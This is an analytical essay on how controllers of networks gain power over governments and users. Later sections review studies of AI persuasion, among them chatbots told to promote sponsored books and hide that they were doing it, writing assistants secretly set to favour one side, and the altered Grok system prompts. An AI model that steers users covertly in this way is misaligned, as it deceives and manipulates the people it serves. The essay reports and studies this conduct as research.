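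In April 2020 Apple and Google, whose operating systems ran nearly all smartphones, announced a tool that would let health apps use Bluetooth in the background to trace contacts. Apps could use it only if the phones themselves did the contact matching. VentureBeat's *Apple and Google prohibit location tracking in new contact tracing guidelines* lists other conditions, including a ban on collecting location data and a limit of one app per country. Apple's *Exposure Notification Addendum* also restricted the tool to governments and developers that governments had approved.

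France asked Apple to lift the Bluetooth restriction for the government's StopCovid app, and Apple refused. The French digital minister, Cédric O, complained that fighting the virus was a job for governments and not necessarily for big American companies (Kar-Gupta and Rose, *France accuses Apple of refusing help with 'StopCovid' app*, 2020), and he launched the app anyway.

The British government gave in and switched its contact-tracing app to Apple and Google's tool. In June 2020, Gould and Bailie, the two officials in charge of the app, reported the results of field tests to ministers in *NHS COVID 19 App* (2020). The government's version had detected 69 per cent of contacts on Android phones but only 4 per cent on iPhones, while a version built on the companies' tool detected 99 per cent on both. The second version was worse at judging distance and would take about six weeks longer to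 finish, but they recommended it because they thought its faults were easier to fix. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said, "Our app won't work because Apple won't change that system" (BBC, *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model*).

France was able to refuse Apple's conditions partly because iPhones made up only 21 per cent of its phone market, compared with roughly half of Britain's. At the detection rates in the British tests, an app that ignored those conditions would have detected about 55 per cent of contacts in France and 37 per cent in Britain.

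StopCovid still did badly, sending 14 warnings in its first three weeks, according to Bloomberg's *France’s Virus App Has a Slow Start, With Just 14 Notifications*. By 4 December, after a relaunch, nearly 11 million people had activated it and it had sent about 16,500 warnings, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale. The app for England and Wales sent about 1.7 million between late September and the end of December, according to *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021). Apple's restriction cannot explain a gap that large, since most French phones ran Android. The two apps also had different rules about when to send a warning.

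Either government could have tried to pass a law forcing Apple to open its Bluetooth settings, but drafting the law and defending it in court would have taken longer than they could wait for an app. Apple and Google used the same power again in April 2021, when they blocked an update that would have asked infected users in England and Wales to upload the list of venues they had visited. Scotland avoided a similar block by putting this function in a separate app, as Meyer explains in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* (2021).

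The companies had a respectable reason for their conditions, since many privacy researchers distrusted central databases. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, supported the 2021 block but worried that two companies could overrule a government. By Dahl's measure, the companies still exercised power, because Britain gave up the design it preferred.

### Facebook without news

Australia and Canada both tried to make Facebook pay news publishers, and Facebook responded both times by removing the news.

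An Australian bill allowed the treasurer to "designate" a platform, which would then have to bargain with publishers and accept an arbitrator's decision if talks failed. On 18 February 2021, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users. It also took down pages belonging to health departments and emergency services, which it said was a mistake. Five days later, the government agreed to change the bill. In Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021), the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, promised a month's notice before any designation and said Facebook would negotiate with publishers. Another amendment, described in the official statement reprinted in Practice Source's *Australia*, required him to consider whether a platform had already contributed to the news industry.

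Facebook then restored the news and signed deals to pay publishers. No treasurer ever designated it, so it avoided arbitration. The government claimed that Facebook and Google had made more than 30 agreements worth over A$200 million, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Bans News Content in Canada Over New ‘Online News Act’*. But in 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, declined to renew its deals.

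Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, after Parliament passed the Online News Act that June. Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, asked Meta to restore news during that summer's wildfires, but it refused. His government had stopped buying advertisements from Meta, but it had spent only about C$10 million a year on them, while Meta's annual revenue was about US$135 billion.

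Canadian outlets lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on the two platforms and about 43 per cent across social media as a whole, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024). Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 stopped posting anywhere. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that engagement with national outlets' Facebook pages fell by about 64 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for local outlets.

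A year into the block, 86 per cent of Canadians still used Facebook or Instagram every month, and only 22 per cent knew that news was missing. Members of political groups kept sharing articles as screenshots. In the worked example's terms, many publishers had a high d, while Meta lost very little without them. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* fairly objects that the study has no figures for how news websites and apps performed. The outlets' total losses may therefore have been smaller than their losses on social media.

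Both countries had tied payment to carrying news, so Meta could avoid paying by dropping it. Australia's second law, passed in August 2026, removes that option. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four companies must pay 2.5 per cent of their local advertising revenue unless they make deals with eight news businesses. They owe this even if they carry no news. The government expects the charge to raise A$350 million to A$400 million a year if no company makes deals, and publishers to receive A$200 million to A$250 million if they all do, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*. A platform could still avoid the charge by giving up its Australian advertising, but that would cost it far more.

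Meta has looked to the United States government for help. It argued that the Australian charge breaches a trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response, as Constantin reports in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* (2026). American trade officials also object to Canada's act. Meta's policy director in Canada said in November 2026 that news would "very likely" return through trade talks between Canada and the United States, as Heer reports in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026).

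Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the Canadian minister responsible, would not discuss the talks. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that he had already conceded that this law and a related one "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Meta has maintained the block on its own for more than three years, but it may need the American government to get the law changed.

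### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relied partly on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. As Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of the network's modems. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for help, and terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, began arriving within days. By 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000 of them, and soldiers used them to direct artillery, fly drones and talk to their commanders.

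Musk or SpaceX has confirmed several restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starlink. In September 2022 Ukrainian officials asked Musk to provide coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control attack drones. SpaceX had also asked the Pentagon to take over paying for the service. Musk publicly withdrew that request in October 2022, and the Pentagon signed a contract the following year.

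Other episodes are disputed. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during the attack. Musk replied that coverage had never been active there, and Isaacson corrected his account. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian offensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2025 Reuters had reported that American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals agreement. Musk said this was false.

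The confirmed cases show that a private citizen could veto some military operations of a country at war, but not that he could dictate its policy. Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then promised that he never would. A threat to turn it off would have been hard to believe, because SpaceX depended on the American government and other Western customers who wanted Ukraine to stay connected. Poland paid for many of the terminals, and its foreign minister said it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

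In February 2026 Starlink's restrictions helped Ukraine. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals, including on drones, so SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked the rest. Russia was not a customer, but its units had also come to rely on Starlink, and they lost their connections. Ukraine then made some of its fastest advances since 2023, though it is unclear how much the cut-off contributed.

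### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions bar American companies from providing services to anyone listed, and the first person listed was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Other reports soon claimed that Microsoft had cut off the court.

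Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had at any point stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. The company said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. This leaves it unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed his account, but he lost it because of the sanctions, and the rest of the court kept its services.

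In April, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That might protect a European government from being cut off, but not a person under sanctions. In November, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, told Le Monde that several American companies had closed his accounts since the United States added him to its sanctions list. The US government didn't own any of these companies, and they gained nothing by losing a customer.

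### States that use other people's networks

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states get this kind of power. People tend to join the network that most others already use, so a few central points end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over one of these points can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

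The state also needs laws and agencies that can make the network's owner cooperate. Farrell and Newman use this to explain why countries with similar positions in a network may differ in power. If courts forbid a government to demand private records, it cannot easily use a data centre on its territory for surveillance.

SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks, is a well-known example of a network that many institutions depend on. It doesn't move money itself, but a bank outside it has great difficulty making international payments. Its member banks own it, and in recent years it has connected more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

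After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's American data centre. European governments learned the extent of this from newspapers in 2006. SWIFT later moved its records of European payments out of the United States, but the European Union signed an agreement in 2010 that let the searches continue under some restrictions.

SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, when American politicians threatened it with sanctions if it kept serving Iran's banks, and the European Union ordered it to disconnect those under European sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, partly because of the cut-off and partly because Europe stopped buying Iranian oil that year. The banks regained access after the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and demanded another cut-off, and SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks despite the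 European Union's opposition.

In 2018, the American government could direct SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, against the wishes of Belgium's European allies. SWIFT's owners and directors were banks, and nearly all of them needed access to dollars. That dependence gave the United States power over SWIFT, just as SWIFT had power over Iran's banks because they depended on its network.

### Two rich men without protection

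In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. Forbes estimated his fortune at $15 billion early the next year. His company, Yukos, pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. He gave money to opposition parties and had argued with President Putin on television about corruption. That October, armed agents arrested him on his plane in Siberia, and he spent ten years in prison for fraud and tax evasion. The government claimed billions in back taxes from Yukos and sold its largest oil-producing subsidiary, which the state company Rosneft soon acquired.

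Russia could produce the oil it badly needed without Khodorkovsky, because the wells and most of the workers stayed where they were. National output kept rising. In 2014 an international tribunal awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay. Their legal claim to the company was worth a great deal on paper but gave them no power over the people who now ran it.

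Jack Ma's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that controlling a system many people depend on gives a person power. He controlled Ant Group, whose payment service, Alipay, had more than a billion users. In October 2020 he gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and criticising financial regulators. Officials summoned him, and on 3 November the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion. Ant then had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 it announced that Ma was giving up control, reducing his voting rights from over half to about 6 per cent.

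Ma could hardly have threatened to switch Alipay off. His engineers lived in China and would probably have obeyed the government, and shoppers could also pay through WeChat, owned by another Chinese company, Tencent. So controlling Alipay gave him power over shops and banks but not over the state. He kept his freedom and most of his wealth, and in 2025 he attended a meeting between President Xi and business leaders.

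### Musk against Trump

Musk left his job in Trump's administration at the end of May 2025 and attacked the president's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American craft that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's rival capsule had returned from its test flight without its crew the previous September, and the main remaining option was to buy seats from Russia.

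Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and a week later he said he regretted some of his posts about Trump. Trump's threat lasted longer. According to The Wall Street Journal, his officials asked agencies that month to list their SpaceX contracts and look for ones they could cancel. The reviewers concluded that most of the contracts were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. In July Trump wrote that he did not intend to destroy Musk's companies and wanted them to thrive.

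Musk and the government each depended on the other. SpaceX had about $22 billion in government contracts, and Tesla's shares lost about $150 billion in value on the day Musk and Trump quarrelled. But SpaceX could probably have replaced some of its contract income more easily than NASA could have replaced the Dragon spacecraft that summer. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, proposed that the government seize SpaceX. American law would have made that slow and difficult, and the company's engineers could have resigned.

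Musk's position protected his contracts but didn't get him the policy he wanted. Congress passed the bill, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

### Who needed whom

| Case | Who depended on whom | Alternatives at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK contact tracing, 2020 | The health service on Apple and Google | An app that missed nearly all contacts on iPhones | Britain accepted the companies' rules |
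| French contact tracing, 2020 | The government on Apple | A similar app, in a country with fewer iPhones | France kept its app, which sent few warnings |
| Australian news, 2021 | Publishers on Facebook | Search engines and their own websites | Both sides compromised |
| Canadian news, since 2023 | Publishers on Meta | Other platforms and their own websites | Meta's block was still in force in November 2026 |
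| Starlink, since 2022 | Ukraine's army on SpaceX | Radio, cables and scarcer satellite links | SpaceX limited some uses but kept the service running |
| ICC, 2025 | The court on Microsoft, and Microsoft on the US government | Other email and office software | The prosecutor lost his account |
| SWIFT, 2012 | Iran's banks on SWIFT | Barter and small intermediaries | The banks lost access until 2016 |
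| Yukos, 2003 | Russia on the company's oilfields | The same oilfields under new managers | The state took most of the company |
| Ant, 2020 | Chinese shoppers on Alipay | WeChat, or Alipay under new rules | Ma gave up control |
| SpaceX, 2025 | The US government and SpaceX on each other | Few other rockets, and Russian seats for astronauts | Neither side carried out its threat |

The private controllers who did well were mostly American companies dealing with foreign governments. Canada could fine Meta but couldn't take over its servers, and France had no authority over the engineers who wrote Apple's software. Khodorkovsky and Ma faced their own governments, in countries where courts rarely stop the state. Of the disputes discussed here, only Musk's was between a company and its own government in a country with independent courts, and it ended roughly in a draw. (The Pentagon's 2026 dispute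 with Anthropic, not discussed here, was another.) These cases are therefore not enough to separate the effect of jurisdiction from the effect of the rule of law.

### How quickly leverage wears out

One objection is that a controller can use this kind of power only once or twice, because dependents who feel threatened will build or find an alternative, which is one of Emerson's balancing operations. Russia's payment cards are the best evidence for this. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks under American sanctions. Russia created a national card system that year, and by the spring of 2015 it was processing domestic payments for both companies' cards. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in 2022, their cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad but still worked in local shops.

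Other substitutes have taken longer or failed.

| Leverage that someone used or feared | Substitute | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard, 2014 | Russia's national card system | Handled domestic payments after about a year |
| SWIFT and Russia, 2014 | Russia's own bank messaging system | Works inside Russia, but few foreign banks have joined |
| SWIFT and Iran, 2018 | INSTEX, a European company for trade with Iran | Completed one transaction and closed in 2023 |
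| Starlink | IRIS², a European network of about 290 satellites | Contract for €10.6 billion signed in December 2024, with full service expected around 2030 |
| Microsoft software | Open-source programs in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein | Moved more than 40,000 mailboxes about 18 months after the cabinet's decision |

Replacing a network is slow when the new one is useful only if others join it. Russia could order its own banks to join a card system, but not foreign banks to join a messaging system. France, Germany and the UK supported INSTEX, but most companies avoided it because they didn't want to risk losing their American business.

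Satellite networks are slow to replace because they cost billions and take years to build and launch. Germany paid for a rival service in Ukraine from the French company Eutelsat, but in April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals there, compared with Starlink's 50,000. Ukraine became more dependent on Musk in November 2025, when its largest mobile operator, Kyivstar, began using Starlink satellites to carry text messages to ordinary phones. In October 2025, four months after Musk's quarrel with Trump, the US Space Force still gave SpaceX five of the seven launches in its next round of national security missions.

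Office software is easier to replace because one organisation can switch alone. The ICC decided in 2025 to move from Microsoft to openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a German government body, and in January 2026 France told its ministries to stop using Teams and Zoom by 2027. Schleswig-Holstein expected to spend €9 million on its transition in 2026 and to save more than €15 million in licence fees. Not all of this spending was a response to someone using leverage. Schleswig-Holstein decided to switch before the ICC dispute, and the European Commission proposed IRIS² before Russia invaded Ukraine.

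Governments can also leave the system in place and change the law. Australia took five and a half years to ensure that Meta could not avoid paying by blocking news. In March 2025, the European Commission used the 2022 Digital Markets Act to order Apple to let other companies' devices use several iPhone features, including running in the background. With a similar rule in 2020, France and Britain might have had a much better case for making Apple change its Bluetooth settings.

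An owner's leverage over a government seems to weaken over time, but usually too slowly to help a government with an urgent need. Britain needed its contact-tracing app in the summer of 2020, and Ukraine needed satellite coverage near Crimea on a particular night. A European satellite network in 2030 would come too late for that night, but it might make future network owners more careful about refusing such requests.

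## Steering what users see and think

When Apple refused France's request or Meta blocked Canadian news, the governments knew that someone was using power against them and could start looking for alternatives. A user whose feed shows fewer posts about one candidate may never find out. Users steered in this way face no demand that they could refuse. If the steering works, it could avoid the resentment that makes a controller's threats less effective over time.

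### How steering differs from advertising

A campaign that wants to reach voters buys advertisements. Voters can usually recognize them as advertisements, and the campaign pays each time one appears. At $10 per thousand views, showing an advertisement ten times to each of 10 million people costs $1 million. A rival can spend another $1 million to show them the opposite message.

Whoever controls a feed or chatbot chooses what all its users see by default. Moving one kind of post up the ranking may take an engineer an afternoon, and it takes about the same work for a thousand users as for a billion. A campaign hurt by the change can still buy advertisements on the system, but it can't buy a different ranking, and it may not know that the ranking changed.

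Most people keep the default. In 2023 X let its users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and the default, a feed that an algorithm selected and ordered. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that 76 per cent of the American users it studied were using the algorithmic feed.

Steering still hurts the controller if users dislike the result. A feed full of posts that bore people will lose visitors and advertising income, though a small change to the feed may lose almost none of either.

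### Sixty-one million reminders to vote

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on about 61 million adult users (Robert Bond and colleagues, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012). About 60 million saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. About 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

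The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records and found that the reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without pictures had no detectable effect. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through its effect on users' friends. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) report in *Social influence and political mobilization* that a repeat of the experiment in 2012 also raised turnout, although such messages usually have less effect in a presidential election, when many others are urging people to vote.

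Facebook sent its reminder to vote to nearly everyone, whatever their politics. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain later pointed out that a company could send one only to supporters of the party it preferred. Each reminder would be visible and harmless, but users could not see who had been left out.

Suppose a service has 20 million adult users and sends the reminder to 8 million it has classified as supporters of party A. Of these, 80 per cent do support party A and the rest support party B. Suppose also that the reminder works equally well on both groups and has no effect on users' friends. The lower estimate below divides the researchers' figure of 60,000 direct votes by 60 million users.

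| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in turnout among those who see the reminder | 0.39 points | 0.1 points |
| Extra votes | 31,200 | 8,000 |
| Net gain for party A | 18,720 | 4,800 |
| Cost of the same gain at $50 a vote | $936,000 | $240,000 |
| Cost of the same gain at $500 a vote | $9.4 million | $2.4 million |

In *Get Out the Vote*, a review of field experiments on turnout, Donald Green and Alan Gerber estimate that door-to-door canvassing costs a few tens of dollars per extra vote. The $500 row is an assumption for a hard-fought election, in which campaigns have already reached the people who are easiest to turn out.

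Several donors in the 2026 midterms could have paid even the highest of these sums, so a single reminder would not give a controller more influence over turnout than a rich opponent could buy. But if canvassers gain roughly one vote for every 15 people they speak to, the donor would need about 280,000 conversations to match the higher estimate. The other party would also notice the canvassers and could send its own. The controller could repeat its gain at the next election by running the same code.

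### What feeds do to political opinions

Changing people's opinions is harder than reminding them to vote. Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta let academics test its feeds on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random selection of these users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but the researchers found no detectable change in their political attitudes or their hostility towards the other party. In a related experiment on Facebook, researchers cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

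Critics have pointed out that Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation during part of this period, so the standard feed may have been milder than normal. The results are still good evidence against the idea that anyone who controls a feed can easily change its users' politics.

The experiment on X tested switching between the two feeds in each direction. Gauthier and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They randomly assigned users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table compares people who switched with similar people who kept their original feed.

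| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | Up 4.7 points | No significant change |
| Thinks the investigations into Trump are unacceptable | Up 5.5 points | No significant change |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | Up 7.4 points | No significant change |
| Follows a conservative account | Up 3.7 points | No significant change |

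Neither switch changed which party people identified with. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often. Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because people began following conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and kept seeing those activists' posts after the algorithm was turned off. This would also help explain the results at Meta, where researchers only switched the algorithm off. But users who had chosen the chronological feed may simply differ from those who kept the default.

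None of this shows that anyone at X meant to help conservatives. The experiment took place a year before Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most replies could have this effect by accident. The effect would still be power by Dahl's measure, but by Weber's definition it would be power only if somebody wanted it. A controller who learns about the effect and leaves the algorithm alone falls somewhere between accident and intent.

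### Writing assistants with an opinion

A feed selects from what other people wrote, but a language model can write the text itself. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to favour one side.

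In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, which researchers usually call small. Few people noticed the slant. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10 per cent of people whose view matched the assistant's and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

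Many people have mixed feelings about social media, which may have made their views easier to shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) reports that people with a biased assistant, including those who accepted none of its suggestions, ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Explaining the bias to participants, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

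Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Neither study measured votes, though, and a half-point shift on a survey about the death penalty does not show that anyone would vote differently.

### Persuasion on request

Researchers have also tested what happens when an AI model openly argues for a candidate or policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The share who intended to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. In similar experiments before Canada's 2025 election,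 the increases were 5 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre when the chatbots could use facts.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one point. They describe a study in *Science* of more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues with 19 models. Among people who had disagreed, the most persuasive version shifted opinions by an average of 26 points on a 100-point scale, but it also made more false claims.

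*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The best performers among ordinary members of the public got £10, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

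| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The AI models mostly won by writing more. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made only about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

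In all these cases, someone told the model which side to argue for, and it did so openly. According to Nature Asia (2025), voters in the American and Canadian experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign could buy this service much as it buys canvassing. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, while the computing for an equally long AI conversation probably costs well under a pound.

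Cheaper persuasion would help anyone who can use the models, including small charities, and their rivals could use the models too. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies controlling those models could still decide which positions the models will argue for.

### Persuasion that users do not notice

Results from open persuasion may not carry over to hidden steering, because people can easily tell that a chatbot sending long arguments for one candidate is trying to persuade them. To measure the difference, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to shop for an e-book in a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the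 time.

The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people. People who noticed nothing count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| A search page placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
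| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Open persuasion added about 41 percentage points compared with random choice. Hiding the attempt halved the effect to about 21 points, which was still far more than the effect of a good place on the search page, roughly what an advertiser can buy today. The labels made little difference to what people chose.

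It is easier to sway someone's choice of book than their vote, because most readers would be happy with any of several books, while few voters feel that way about candidates. The political experiments closest to hidden steering, on X's feed and on writing assistants, had smaller effects. The 13 points from open debate are not a sound estimate of what a company could do secretly.

### The changes to Grok

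Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and people on X can call on it in public conversations. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, written instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. An employee can change the system prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread it. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, but did not name the person. The company reversed the change, promised stricter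 reviews and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

The published prompts helped outsiders follow the next incident. In early July xAI added an instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in posts. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised, blaming an update that had been active for 16 hours.

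These incidents show how few people it takes to change what a chatbot tells millions of users. They are weaker evidence that the public would notice such changes, because all three had conspicuous results. If the employee in May had made Grok slightly less favourable to one side only when people asked about South Africa, detecting the change might have taken a careful experiment. Publishing system prompts would not reveal a slant that a company had trained into the model.

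### Whether the influence lasts

The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. In the experiment with Harris and Trump chatbots before the 2024 election, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

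Advertisers have to pay for every new message, so it is a serious problem for them when the persuasive effect fades. A system's controller may talk to the same user again the next day at little extra cost. But nobody has yet shown that the effects of repeated conversations add up. The early conversations might persuade everyone who is open to persuasion, so that later ones have little further effect.

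Users may not resist steering even when they discover it. Shoppers in the e-book experiment could swap their chosen book for $1. When Salvi and colleagues told them about the sponsorship and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. People would probably react more strongly if they learned that a company had been steering their votes, and regulators and journalists might react more strongly still.

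Competition offers some protection. If two assistants of equal size lean in opposite directions, much of their effect on an election could cancel out, as it does when two campaigns spend equally. But users who haven't noticed the steering have no reason to switch. In the X experiment, people who moved to the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut back on using the site than those who stayed on the chronological one. Even users who notice will stay if losing the system would bother them more than the slant does. Competition also does little about a slant that all the leading systems share, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar text.

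## How much others depend on AI suppliers

People are more likely to put up with a slanted assistant, and firms to accept an unwelcome demand from their AI supplier, when the model is worth a lot to them, the alternatives are poor and switching is difficult or expensive. AI models are already worth a great deal to some customers, but the alternatives are good and improving quickly.

### Users and firms

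OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google's Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. These figures measure how many people a supplier could steer, but not how much each of them would lose without the service. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that more than 70 per cent of consumers' messages had nothing to do with work. Someone who wants a recipe or a draft of a birthday speech can immediately get one from a rival for free.

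In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection regulator objected to it. The block was a rough test of how much people depended on the service. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing the block, so some of them still had access to ChatGPT. Programmers now give far more of their work to AI models, so a similar block would probably hurt them more today, but they also have more models to turn to.

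A small share of users depend on one particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. When OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, the company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom thought of the model as a friend and would have seen any other as a poor substitute.

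Around the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI in some part of their business. Many of them could have stopped without much trouble. A firm that has built its own product on a supplier's model has more to lose if the supplier cuts it off, because its customers would notice too.

### Three suppliers with 88 per cent

The best-known estimate of concentration among AI suppliers comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveyed about 500 American managers who make decisions about AI. In December 2025, it estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88 per cent of the corporate market for model access through an API, the connection one company's software uses to send requests to another's.

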